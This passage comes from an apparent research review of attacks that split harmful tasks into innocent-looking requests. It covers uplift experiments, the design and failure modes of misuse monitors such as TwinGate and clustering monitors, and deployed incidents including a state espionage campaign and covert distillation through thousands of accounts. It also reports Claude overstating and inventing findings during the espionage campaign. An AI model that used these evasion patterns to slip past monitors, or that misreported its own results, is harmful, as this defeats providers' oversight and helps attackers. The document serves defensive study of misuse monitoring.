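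The 2026 models completed fewer split tasks than some smaller and older ones. GPT-5.6 Sol finished 20 percentage points fewer than GPT-5-mini, with additional refusals accounting for 11 of those points and additional mistakes for the other 9. Kothamasu and colleagues read the agents' work and attribute the mistakes to overthinking. If they are right, these mistakes offer only fragile protection, since developers have strong commercial reasons to fix overthinking. Across all seven agents, refusals explain at most a third of the failures on split tasks. Most of the other failures were ordinary errors, such as badly formed commands.

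The gain from splitting also depends on how often the agents refuse the whole task. Kothamasu and colleagues ran three of the agents on 365 tasks from an older benchmark, MT-AgentRisk. The agents refused only 20% to 55% of these tasks when given them whole, and splitting raised completion from about 30% to between 45% and 51%.

As a control, they gave the whole tasks to a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed. It attempted every task and completed none, so willingness alone was not enough. GPT-4o did the splitting, so the study doesn't show whether a weak model could have done it. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of hard cybersecurity tasks alone. It solved 36.7% to 40.0% of them when it directed GPT-5.2 agents that did not know the full task.

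Fixed rules decide about three quarters of DeCompBench's checks, for example by looking for a changed database entry, and GPT-4o helps judge the rest. GPT-4o's judgments matched a human's in 91% of the cases the human reviewed. This makes the scores more reliable than most in this field. But a simulated company has no suspicious colleagues or security staff, so completing a task there may be easier than at a real company.

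Fraud research has found similar results. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) compares how much models helped with parts of a task when the purpose looked malicious and when it looked benign. The average usability rating of the answers was higher under the benign framing for every model tested, rising from 1.25 to 2.03 for Claude Sonnet 4.

### Model size and partial refusals

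Liao and colleagues tested whether larger models give more help when they answer the parts of a split task. They collected 600 harmful goals from twelve fields. One Qwen model without refusals split every goal and combined the answers, and only the model that answered the parts changed. Four language models then chose the more useful result in each pair they compared. Within both the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, they tended to choose the results from larger models.

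The judges often disagreed. In the comparison of Qwen3-32B with GPT-5.2, all four chose the same winner for only 20.5% of the goals. Their agreement was 0.07 on a standard scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

When the judges instead scored each result from 0 to 1, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.98, but even the smallest Qwen3 model averaged 0.85. That model has only 0.6 billion parameters and is unlikely to be of much use to a criminal. The scoring method favors convincing, specific text, which may still be wrong. Liao and colleagues also did not measure what the unrestricted Qwen model could do alone, so their experiment ranks models by how much they help but does not measure uplift.

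Their count of refusals is more informative. GPT-5.2 refused 1.8% of the parts outright and partially refused another 19.2%, meaning it declined the request but still gave some relevant information. DeepSeek-Chat refused 11.1% outright and 5.0% partially, and its answers tended to lose to those of the larger Qwen and Gemma models. A partial refusal is often the best response for an honest user because it comes with a safe explanation, but someone collecting pieces for a split task can keep the explanation and ignore the warning.

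A provider that reports only its refusal rate may overstate its protection. Mahato (2026) makes this point about biology assistants in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* and tries to measure what information remains in their answers. None of the automated checkers that scored several criteria at once met the standards Mahato had set in advance.

### Better open-weight models

Measured uplift also depends on which unrestricted models the adversary already has. Brown and colleagues repeated their biology test with stronger open-weight models in the adversary's role:

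| Adversary's model | Alone | With GPT-5 | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 25% | 50.6% | about 25 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 10 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 0 points |

With Qwen3-235B the uplift is zero, with a margin of error of 6 points, yet the adversary answers far more questions correctly than with the small model. A falling uplift can therefore mean that the danger has moved to models that no provider supervises. A Qwen3 model helped to set the answer key, which may have inflated Qwen3-235B's score. The uplift also depends on the guarded model, as Gemini 2.5 still added 12 points to the same adversary's score.

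In the same test, Llama 3.1 405B scored only 34% alone and gained 37 points with help from GPT-5. That uplift is misleading, because the model's low score came partly from its refusals, which a serious adversary would remove. The right baseline is the best open-weight model with its refusals removed.

DeCompBench has a similar problem. Its weak control is a model with 8 billion parameters, but the open-weight GLM-5.3 completed 53.0% of the split tasks, more than either GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. An adversary with GLM-5.3 might get no uplift from the other two models on these tasks. The benchmark is good evidence that splitting avoids refusals, but weaker evidence that the guarded models give an adversary something they could not get elsewhere.

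A usage restriction on hosted models is therefore useful mainly for tasks that those models can do and the best open-weight models cannot. Those tasks keep changing, so the tests have to change too. If open-weight models stay less than a year behind, questions that only hosted models can answer today may be useless for testing within a year. A rule that covered only hosted models would protect less each year, whereas a freeze that also stopped the training of new open-weight models would keep the gap roughly the same, apart from gains through better software.

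### People and research projects

A weak model is only a rough substitute for a human adversary. A person can notice a suspicious answer, consult a textbook or try something in a laboratory, but may also give up sooner. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that automated tests are easy to repeat but model this back-and-forth poorly, whereas trials with people measure uplift directly.

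Such trials have their own difficulties. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) lists one in which 100 people worked on research tasks related to biological threats, and help from a language model made no significant difference. With 25 people in each group, the trial could have missed a small or moderate effect. Participants also work on safer substitutes for the real task, and help with the substitute may not carry over.

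These results are even harder to apply to a ban on capability advancement, because the experiments covered biology questions, computer break-ins, fraud and sabotage, none of which resembles a long research project. A valid test would need AI research tasks that guarded models refuse, but most models help with AI research freely. Researchers could instead instruct a model to refuse some harmless kind of development work, such as improving a spam filter, and measure how much of that work a weaker model can complete by sending it split requests. They would also need a score that gives partial credit, such as the share of a known method's gain, which Epoch AI used, because even a partly successful research project can make the next model better.

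## Experiments on detecting composite intent

Most of the adversaries in the uplift experiments faced little beyond a model's refusals. Providers can also use monitors, and since 2025 several research groups have built and tested monitors for split tasks. These differ mainly in how much data they examine, from a single request to the traffic of every account on a service.

Many of the studies report AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC does not account for how rare harmful items are or where the provider sets the blocking threshold, so a monitor with a high AUC can still be useless in practice.

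### One request at a time

Brown and colleagues (2025) tested how well a stateless filter recognises the parts of a split task. A small model split two sets of questions into parts. One set contained harmful questions that leading models refuse, and the other contained WMDP questions, which the same models answer freely. The filter's task was to classify each part by the set it came from. Llama Guard 3, a freely available safety filter from Meta, had an AUC of only 0.60, compared with 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks.

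They then trained the filter on a fifth of the adversary's requests, data that a provider would rarely have. Its AUC rose to 0.76 for split tasks and 0.89 for jailbreaks. At 0.76, the filter still rates a harmless part as more suspicious than a harmful one about a quarter of the time. It probably learned largely to recognize subject matter, because the refused questions dealt with more dangerous topics. If so, it would also flag honest researchers who work on those topics.

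### A whole conversation

A monitor that reads a whole conversation can catch someone who asks for all the parts in one conversation. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed a lightweight version in 2025. After each new message, a language model reads the conversation so far and estimates whether the requests add up to a harmful goal. They also published DecomposedHarm, a collection of split tasks that later studies have used.

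For *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) of the University of Oxford took 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks from this collection. They used Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 to simulate both the agent and its tools, turning each list of requests into a full transcript. They then tested 17 monitor configurations, including Chen's prompts. They also examined whether a monitor raises the alarm at the right moment, which earlier tests had mostly ignored.

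They defined a harm window for this, which opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. The median window is ten messages long. The table shows the results with Gemma 4 as the monitor, at settings that flag at most 10% of harmless conversations.

| What the monitor does | AUC | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag inside the window |
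|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the agent's current message alone | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
| Reads everything and judges the overall intent | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
| Reads everything and judges the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
| Picks out suspicious passages, then scores them | 0.953 | 93% | 50% |
| Uses Chen's simplest prompt | 0.945 | 94% | 14% |

Almost all the badly timed flags came too early. Early flags are better than late ones for a provider that wants to prevent harm, but they have to rely on preparatory steps, many of which honest users also take. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags and found that most were on preparation of this kind, while one conversation contained nothing harmful up to that point. Accepting flags up to four messages before the window raises the shares in the last column by 14 to 27 percentage points. However, the shares are somewhat too high because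 the team chose the thresholds on the same harmless conversations that it used for scoring. Choosing them on separate conversations lowered the shares by about 12 points on average.

The first row of the table suggests that the test is fairly easy. A monitor given only the agent's current message should do badly if a task is well split, yet it reached 0.904. Many of the transcripts must therefore contain a message that looks harmful by itself.

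The monitors also had trouble with refusals. Pramod and colleagues made copies of the harmful transcripts in which the agent instead refuses at the point where the harm would have begun. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these copies. A provider might not mind these flags, since the users did have harmful goals, but the result suggests that the monitors respond partly to the subject of a conversation and not only to what the agent does.

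All of these results come from synthetic data. One model wrote every agent message and tool output, and language models marked where the harm began. When two models marked the same 40 transcripts, they chose the same message in 67.5% of them. According to the study, a good score does not show that a monitor would withstand someone deliberately trying to defeat it.

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, make timing the main goal of their system, TurnGate. It examines each draft answer before the user receives it, to find the earliest point at which that answer, combined with the earlier ones, would give the user enough to do harm. This seems a better criterion than general suspicion, because the user can keep getting answers until one of them would complete something dangerous. It only works if the conversation contains all the answers the user has collected, which is no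 longer true once the user opens a second conversation.

### One account's history

To detect tasks split across separate conversations, Brown and colleagues classified accounts instead of individual requests. They simulated users with 10 to 400 past requests and used a classifier to label each user as harmful or harmless.

The simplest monitor tested reads only the most recent requests, fewer than 100 at a time. It worked well when about half of a harmful user's requests were harmful. It failed when harmful requests were a small share of the total, because it no longer read the older ones.

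A second version keeps the 30 requests that the single-request filter rated most suspicious, however old they are, and a language model reads them together. With Llama 3 70B as the reader, the AUC was 0.86, up from 0.71 when the same model judged single requests. The smaller filter trained on the adversary's requests improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, so a monitor apparently needs a fairly strong model to make use of the history. The method adds little overhead, since the provider stores a few dozen requests per user and runs one additional check.

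Even this version produced many more false positives when harmful requests made up a small share of an account's history. Its choice of 30 requests also depends on the weak single-request filter. The approach assumes the provider can trace all of a person's requests to one account.

### Searching the traffic of every account

A monitor that doesn't rely on accounts must find related requests among millions of unrelated ones. An ordinary search for similar text would not group requests as different as the robot builder's.

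Liao and colleagues trained a small encoder to find requests that belong to the same split task. An encoder is a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, and a search system treats texts with similar lists as related. They trained it on pairs of requests from the same split task, so that requests with a shared goal get similar lists even if their subjects differ. When a new request arrives, the system finds the earlier requests with the most similar lists and has a language model judge what task they might serve together.

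With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the system recognised 52% of the requests that belonged to harmful tasks when it had one earlier request as context, and 74% when it had five. When Liao and colleagues gave the judge five requests that actually came from the same task, it recognised 77%. Even with perfect grouping, then, this judge would miss nearly a quarter of the harmful requests.

Their other experiment separates the effect of traffic volume from the effect of similar requests. They hid the parts of split tasks among 50,000 real requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For 95.7% of the parts, the encoder's closest match came from the right task. Adding the parts of 24 other tasks lowered this to 91.0%. Adding five similar-looking requests from other tasks for each part lowered it to 77.2%. A large amount of unrelated traffic therefore has little effect on the search,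 but a modest number of users with similar questions makes it much less reliable.

### TwinGate

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) is much faster because it makes the decision without a language-model judge. Sun, Li and colleagues assume that account details are worthless because an adversary can change them, so the system uses only the text of each request, which it passes through two encoders.

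TwinGate compares each new request with earlier ones using two encoders. The first measures literal meaning. If the new request is nearly identical to an earlier one, it gets the same decision, so that common questions aren't blocked just because many users ask them. Otherwise, TwinGate uses the second encoder, which measures intent. Its training pulls the parts of each harmful task and the undivided request close together, and pushes harmless requests away from them. If the new request is very close in intent to any earlier one, TwinGate blocks it.

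A first part usually passes because it has nothing yet to match. In one test, the first block came at request 2.65 on average, after the adversary had received one or two answers. Waiting for two matches instead of one delayed the first block to request 3.40, though it would presumably protect honest users better.

TwinGate blocked at least one part of more than 76% of harmful tasks and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of individual harmless requests. A task counted as caught if one part was blocked, even if all the others got through. In the same comparison, a sequential monitor of Chen's type caught a fairly similar share of tasks but wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless requests.

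TwinGate is also practical to run. On four graphics chips, it handled more than 1,700 requests per second and delayed 99% of them by less than 0.3 seconds. One chip with 40 gigabytes of memory can hold about 6 million past requests. At 1,000 requests per second, that covers only 100 minutes of traffic, so a large service would need many chips or would have to delete old requests quickly. TwinGate can merge similar entries to save space, and its accuracy held up well when it stored only one entry for every four requests.

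### A monitor that looks for clusters

The monitor that Brown and colleagues presented in May 2026 watches AI agents rather than chat users, and it collects weak signs of suspicion from many accounts:

1. A standard monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. An encoder places the request in a cluster of related requests from all users, or starts a new cluster.
3. If the request itself looks fairly suspicious, or its cluster has gathered enough moderately suspicious activity, a language model reads the most suspicious items in the cluster together.
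4. The language model decides whether they belong to one attack, and the service allows or refuses the request.

The system compares each request with a summary of every cluster instead of with every past request, and most traffic never reaches the language model. As a result, about 99% of requests have almost no added delay.

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on cybersecurity tasks that gpt-oss-120b had split among GPT-5.2 agents, mixed with ordinary coding and web-browsing sessions. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the monitor caught between 81.1% and 87.2% of attacks and wrongly stopped 2.35% to 3.09% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor that evaluated each conversation separately caught 75.0% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 2.72%.

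With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1.47%, and the standard one caught 55%. At a more aggressive setting, the new monitor caught 85.0% of attacks and wrongly stopped 4.30% of harmless conversations, while the standard monitor had to stop 9.01% to catch as many attacks. The new monitor also detected attacks about 30% earlier. On a measure that emphasises slow detections, the number of harmful steps before the alarm fell from 37.2 to 25.4.

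Brown and colleagues write that the monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic becomes very large, but their main figures only partly support this. The share of attacks caught falls, partly because of the stricter false-positive rate. The lead over the standard monitor hardly changes; it is 6 to 12 points at the lower volume and about 11 at the higher one. Both volumes are tiny by commercial standards. On a large service, harmless conversations might outnumber harmful ones by a million to one, and nobody has published a test at that ratio.

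### Results under deliberate attack

Both cross-account systems were also tested by their designers against attackers with full knowledge of how the systems worked. An automated attacker that succeeded 99% of the time against an undefended model succeeded about 9% of the time against TwinGate. The strongest attacker, which had an exact copy of the system, reached 18%. Further attempts did not help it, because TwinGate stored each failed attempt, which made later requests for the same task easier to recognise.

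Six people spent two months testing the clustering monitor with more than 100,000 attacks. They found that it sometimes failed to group related requests, and that old, ambiguous items could stay in its memory and cause false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the design to reduce both problems. The monitor caught 528 of 644 sessions of one type of attack and all 29 of another. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people reused similar attempts across accounts. Brown and colleagues conclude that a determined adversary can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

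These are encouraging results. They also come from each system's own designers, on traffic that the designers put together.

### False alarms on a large service

A false-positive rate of 0.2% sounds very low, but it has to be set against the amount of harmless traffic. Suppose that a service receives 100 million requests and that 100 of them belong to harmful tasks. Suppose also that a monitor catches 76% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.2% of the others. The true and false flags are then

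$$100 \times 0.76 = 76 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 99{,}999{,}900 \times 0.002 \approx 200{,}000.$$

Only about one flag in 2,600 is correct. The traffic figures are assumed for this example, and so is the catch rate, because TwinGate's 76% refers to tasks rather than requests. If the 100 harmful requests formed 20 tasks of five parts each, and the monitor flagged only one part in each of 76% of the tasks, only about 15 flags would be correct, alongside the 200,000 false ones.

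Whether this is tolerable depends on what happens after a flag. If the service declines to answer, each user loses about one answer in 500, which many would barely notice. If people review every flag at one minute each, the work takes 3,300 hours, or one day's work for more than 400 people. Automatic account bans would be indefensible, because the false-positive rate would have to be about 2,600 times lower for half of the flags to be correct.

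A second check can reduce the number of false flags, and the clustering monitor uses its language model for this purpose. If the second check wrongly confirmed 1% of the false flags, 2,000 would remain. The actual share would probably be higher, since both checks use the same text and are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

The ratio also improves if violations are common. With 100,000 harmful requests instead of 100, there would be 76,000 true flags against the same 200,000 false ones. Violations of a ban on advancing AI might well be common, because many more organisations want better AI than want weapons. However, an average false-positive rate does not show how often a monitor wrongly flags the people whose permitted work most resembles the forbidden kind.

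### A test with matched benign requests

The August 2026 study by Sun and colleagues, which has the same first author as TwinGate, measures this. It uses 91 programming tasks split into 365 parts. For these parts, language models wrote 11,393 matched benign requests with innocent settings. Automatic tests confirmed that an answer to each one supplies the same working piece of code as an answer to the adversary's request. The study also includes many unrelated requests as background, mostly from WildChat.

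Because the researchers rotate the adversary's role among the requests for each part, a monitor can't succeed by learning the adversary's style.

The researchers compared ten policies. One has no defence, and eight are monitors that a provider could build, including adaptations of TwinGate, the clustering monitor and Chen's sequential monitor. The tenth is told exactly which part of which task each request supplies, information no real provider would have. The limits on wrongful blocking were again 1% of matched benign requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. The researchers set each monitor's threshold on one group of tasks and measured its performance on another, with one attempt per part.

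| Policy | Adversary succeeds | Matched requests refused | Unrelated requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Filter on words and phrases | 94.6% | 1.32% | 0% |
| Single-request safety model | 100% | 0% | 0.50% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Clustering monitor | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Sequential monitor | 97.6% | 0.64% | 0.14% |
| Language model with task descriptions | 94.4% | 1.38% | 0% |
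| Language model with a record of parts supplied | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Comparison with known parts | 93.9% | 1.42% | 0% |
| Exact knowledge of every part | 0% | 22.3% | 0% |

Every policy either let the adversary succeed nearly every time or exceeded a limit. The sequential monitor was the best of those that stayed within both limits, and it stopped fewer than 3% of tasks. In the rows with a 100% success rate and no refusals, the thresholds had to be so lenient that the monitors blocked nothing. At settings where TwinGate stayed within the limit on matched requests and blocked something, it refused between 43% and 63% of unrelated traffic, compared with under 0.2% in its designers' own test.

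A second group of tasks, from 11 families that were new to all the defences, gave similar results. Every policy within the limits let the adversary succeed at least 99% of the time with one attempt and always with two. The sequential monitor cut the success rate to 2.5%, but it refused 64.7% of matched requests. Even when the researchers chose the thresholds with hindsight, the lowest success rate within the 1% limit was 96.3%. When up to 10% of matched requests could be refused, the lowest rate fell to 60.3%.

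The monitors failed because they could not detect which answers would be combined, as the proofs about split tasks predict. They could identify what a request asked for, and five of the eight scoring methods distinguished requests for a relevant part from unrelated traffic with an AUC of about 0.97 to 0.99. But the monitors blocked the adversary's requests hardly more often than the matched ones, with a median ratio between the two rates of 1.03 on the new families.

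The monitors did worse against repeated attempts. To check that a good defence could score well on their test, Sun and colleagues included a setting in which two of the simpler monitors did well. With one attempt, the adversary succeeded 8.75% of the time against one monitor and never against the other. With two attempts, it succeeded almost 99% of the time against both. In a separate experiment, an adversary that learned only from which requests the service refused succeeded in 99.4% of cases, compared with 47.2% for one that never adapted.

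### Objections to the synthetic data

Sun and colleagues had to invent most of this traffic because no public data show how often ordinary users ask for the same things as an adversary, which accounts belong together, or who combines the answers. Their results therefore show how monitors behave under certain conditions but don't measure how common those conditions are. The tasks are all small programming exercises connected with cybersecurity, and there are only 11 new families.

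The matched requests also had a flaw. Each began with the same 162 characters, which the adversary's original requests lacked. Four of the monitors read only the first 400 characters, so they usually stopped before reaching the question. When the researchers removed the shared opening, the scores no longer distinguished the matched requests from the originals, but most scores could still identify relevant parts. This supports the main explanation. The 400-character limit may still have made those four monitors look worse in the main comparison than they would be in use.

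The comparison is also somewhat unfair to existing systems. Every monitor used only the requests, although some were originally designed to use the model's answers or an agent's tool use as well. The adapted versions may therefore be weaker than the originals.

A provider could dispute the limits too. A 1% cap on refusals of matched requests is strict if the alternative is a catastrophe, and Anthropic at first accepted much heavier blocking of legitimate biology on Fable 5. But a ban on ordinary-looking software work would probably provoke complaints long before the refusal rate reached 10%.

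The amount of matched traffic also matters. When the new families had only one matched request for each of the adversary's, the sequential monitor held the adversary to 39.8% with one attempt, but five attempts raised this to 84.2%. A monitor may therefore be somewhat useful for a task whose parts few other people need.

### Why the studies disagree

The favourable studies and the unfavourable one used different harmless traffic. TwinGate drew its harmless requests from general collections and removed anything doubtful with a safety filter. The clustering monitor had to tell attacks from ordinary coding and browsing. In both cases a monitor can do well by recognising unusual subjects. Sun and colleagues removed that shortcut by filling their traffic with people who wanted exactly what the adversary wanted. The experiment by Liao and colleagues falls between the favourable and unfavourable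 studies and fits the same pattern, since similar-looking requests hurt their search far more than a large volume of unrelated ones.

The studies also differ in what information the monitor had about accounts. Conversation and account monitors receive requests that are already linked. Cross-account monitors have to infer the links from the text, which works only as long as few other people write similar text. Sun and colleagues measured the effect of this missing information using the policy that identifies every part exactly. When it kept a separate record for each account, an adversary with new accounts always succeeded. When it kept one record for the whole service, it stopped every task but refused 22.3% of matched requests. A monitor with data on who receives the answers would have stopped every task without refusing anyone else.

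The two findings on repeated attempts are compatible, though they appear to conflict. Each failed attempt gives TwinGate another example to match, and it can block everything close to that example with little harm if no honest requests are nearby. In the test with matched requests, honest requests are always nearby. The limits then force the monitor to let most of these requests through, so a second attempt is usually enough to succeed.

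Which study is the better guide therefore depends on the rule being enforced. For a rule against building a weapon that requires rare knowledge, the harmless traffic may resemble that in the favourable studies, and a cross-account monitor could be worth its false alarms. Most steps in AI development closely resemble ordinary programming, so a provider enforcing a freeze would face conditions much closer to those in Sun and colleagues' test. No published experiment has yet tried to detect split AI research, and only the providers, who hold the real traffic, could measure how many matched requests it contains.

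## Incidents on deployed systems

Since 2025, AI providers have published reports on some of the misuse they found in their real traffic. The experiments could only imitate such misuse. The adversaries in the reported cases split their work for profit or for a government, and many had money and plenty of user accounts.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a series of computer break-ins by a group that it believes worked for the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, gives the main account. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

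The group had built a program around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The program divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also pretended to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. Anthropic calls this pretence the key to getting Claude to cooperate, so we can't tell from this case how much the group could have done by splitting tasks alone.

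Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. If that cut the human share of the effort to 10–20%, the same staff could have handled five to ten times as much work. The true gain was probably smaller, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results. Most of the tools were standard open-source software. Anthropic does not estimate what the group could have achieved with an open-weight model, so the uplift from using Claude is unknown.

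Anthropic attributes the discovery to "the sustained nature of the attack" but does not say what first alerted it. Its investigators then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, and banned accounts as they found them. The group's program kept the overall plan and combined results from many sessions, so the investigators must have had to combine evidence across sessions too. Anthropic does not say when the campaign began or how much the group stole. It found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams, and banning Claude accounts would not have removed those teams from the victims' networks.

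Outsiders could check little of this, because Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that security companies usually share to help others look for the same intruders. Several security researchers complained about the omission. One of them, Dan Tentler, doubted that attackers could get so much useful work out of models that frustrate everyone else. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Claude's invented results lend some support to Tentler's doubts about how much the model achieved, but they give less reason to doubt that the campaign took place.

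### Split work in later cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several of them clearly involved task splitting.

One Iranian actor used free accounts, registered to 16 one-person organisations, to build software for spying on people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards worked less consistently when the actor divided the work into ordinary web-development tasks and spread them over later, smaller sessions. This agrees with the laboratory results, but Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the split requests, so readers cannot calculate how much splitting helped. Anthropic also does not say how the accounts were discovered, how long the work had gone on or whether the software was used against anyone.

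A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Its members hid what the software was for and divided the work so that no single session revealed their full intent. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic found the accounts during an internal investigation into suspected weapons work and banned them. By then the group had built simulation software that runs without Claude. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon.

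A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers, ask for quotes and draft tender documents for goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic writes that such work is particularly hard to identify because each request seems "individually mundane". But the manager also used Claude to write briefings that openly described the scheme as a way around European trade controls. Someone who wrote such briefings without Claude would leave Anthropic much less evidence.

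Other adversaries divided the work among several companies' models. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks of April 2026, it sent about 2.36 million messages, and at least 25,000 people took part in the conversations. Models from other companies handled pictures and suggested replies for the studio's human workers. Claude's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single exchange showed the fraud. Anthropic shared its findings with the other companies because each had seen only its own part of the operation.

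A platform for life scientists resembled the arrangement that Jones and colleagues tested in 2024. It served dozens of researchers in regions where Anthropic does not offer its models, and its developer added a feature that sent requests to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude would refuse them. Part of the platform's traffic went through a service that kept no record of the content. Anthropic discovered the platform in May 2026, after a filter blocked a grant application for work that could make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic banned the accounts that month, but the operator regained access within days. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

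Sometimes the evidence comes from outside the AI service. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes malware that requests short pieces of code from Google's Gemini model while running. The group thinks people would be unlikely to call these requests malicious without knowing about the software that sends them. Its analysts learned the requests' purpose by examining copies of the malware.

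### Distillation through thousands of accounts

Covert distillation is the clearest real example of requests that look permitted but serve to advance capabilities. Many developers legitimately distil their own models. The disputes concern developers who distil another company's model without permission by sending it very large numbers of ordinary questions and tasks.

In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, the company accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused a fourth, Alibaba, in a letter to US senators. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) gives the letter's figures, and the September report added further campaigns:

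| Developer | Period | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Not given |
| Moonshot | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 13 million | Not given |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
| Alibaba | 22 April–5 June | About 28.8 million | About 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May–July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 on the busiest day |
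| Moonshot | May–July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| Zhipu | 17 days, June–July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their totals cannot be added. The later figures for Moonshot and DeepSeek may also include requests from those companies' own customers. According to Anthropic, both companies secretly passed some of these requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers as their own models' work, and kept exchanges for training.

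A limit on requests per account would have done little against the campaign in the June letter. Its 28.8 million exchanges, spread evenly over 25,000 accounts and 45 days, come to about 26 per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might send. At the later peak of nearly 3 million a day from some 3,500 accounts, the average was about 850, which is much easier to notice.

Anthropic's February report includes a typical request, which asks for careful, data-based analysis and looks harmless. The campaigns were detectable because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of such requests tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. There was also evidence outside the text of the requests. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic at coordinated times, and metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Other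 companies had also seen some of the same actors on their services.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic has not said how long it took to detect most of the other campaigns.

Google's February report describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google's systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the model's private reasoning. Google Threat Intelligence Group attributes such attempts to companies and researchers around the world, without naming any.

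In a February memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of still trying to "free-ride" on American models and said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting past its defences, according to Taipei Times (2026), which drew on a Bloomberg report. A Reuters report carried by The News quotes OpenAI as linking some of the accounts to DeepSeek employees. In an April memo, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused actors in China and elsewhere of industrial-scale distillation, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

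### Help with AI research

The Chinese developers used Claude for more than distillation. Anthropic reports that Alibaba also used it to research model architecture, build internal systems for developing models, and create practice environments for reinforcement learning. Zhipu had it write tasks, score training data and judge the output of other models. SenseTime used it to write distillation software and to start and monitor training runs.

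A freeze on capability advancement would forbid all of these uses, though they resemble work that Anthropic's legitimate customers do every day. The uses broke Anthropic's rules mainly because of who the developers were (Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China) and what they did with the results. None of the uses required changing Claude's weights. These cases show that companies already use models they do not control to develop their own.

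They do not show how much the companies gained. Anthropic says Alibaba used the collected answers to help train three versions of its Qwen models. It also says that Anthropic's own experiments produced significant improvements from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Anthropic has not published a comparison of any Chinese model with and without the copied data, which would require the developer's cooperation.

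The accused companies appear to have said little in public. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who points out that distillation is common throughout the industry and describes the accusation as an attempt to "kick away the ladder". His first point is true, and Anthropic agrees with it. It does not answer the charge that the companies used false accounts. (Anthropic accused SenseTime itself in September, of buying records of other people's exchanges with Claude.)

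### The Las Vegas explosion

On 1 January 2025, a US soldier blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He died, and seven people had minor injuries. Police later disclosed that he had asked ChatGPT questions while preparing, including some about explosives and buying fireworks. The local sheriff called it the first case he knew of in the United States of someone using ChatGPT to help build an explosive device.

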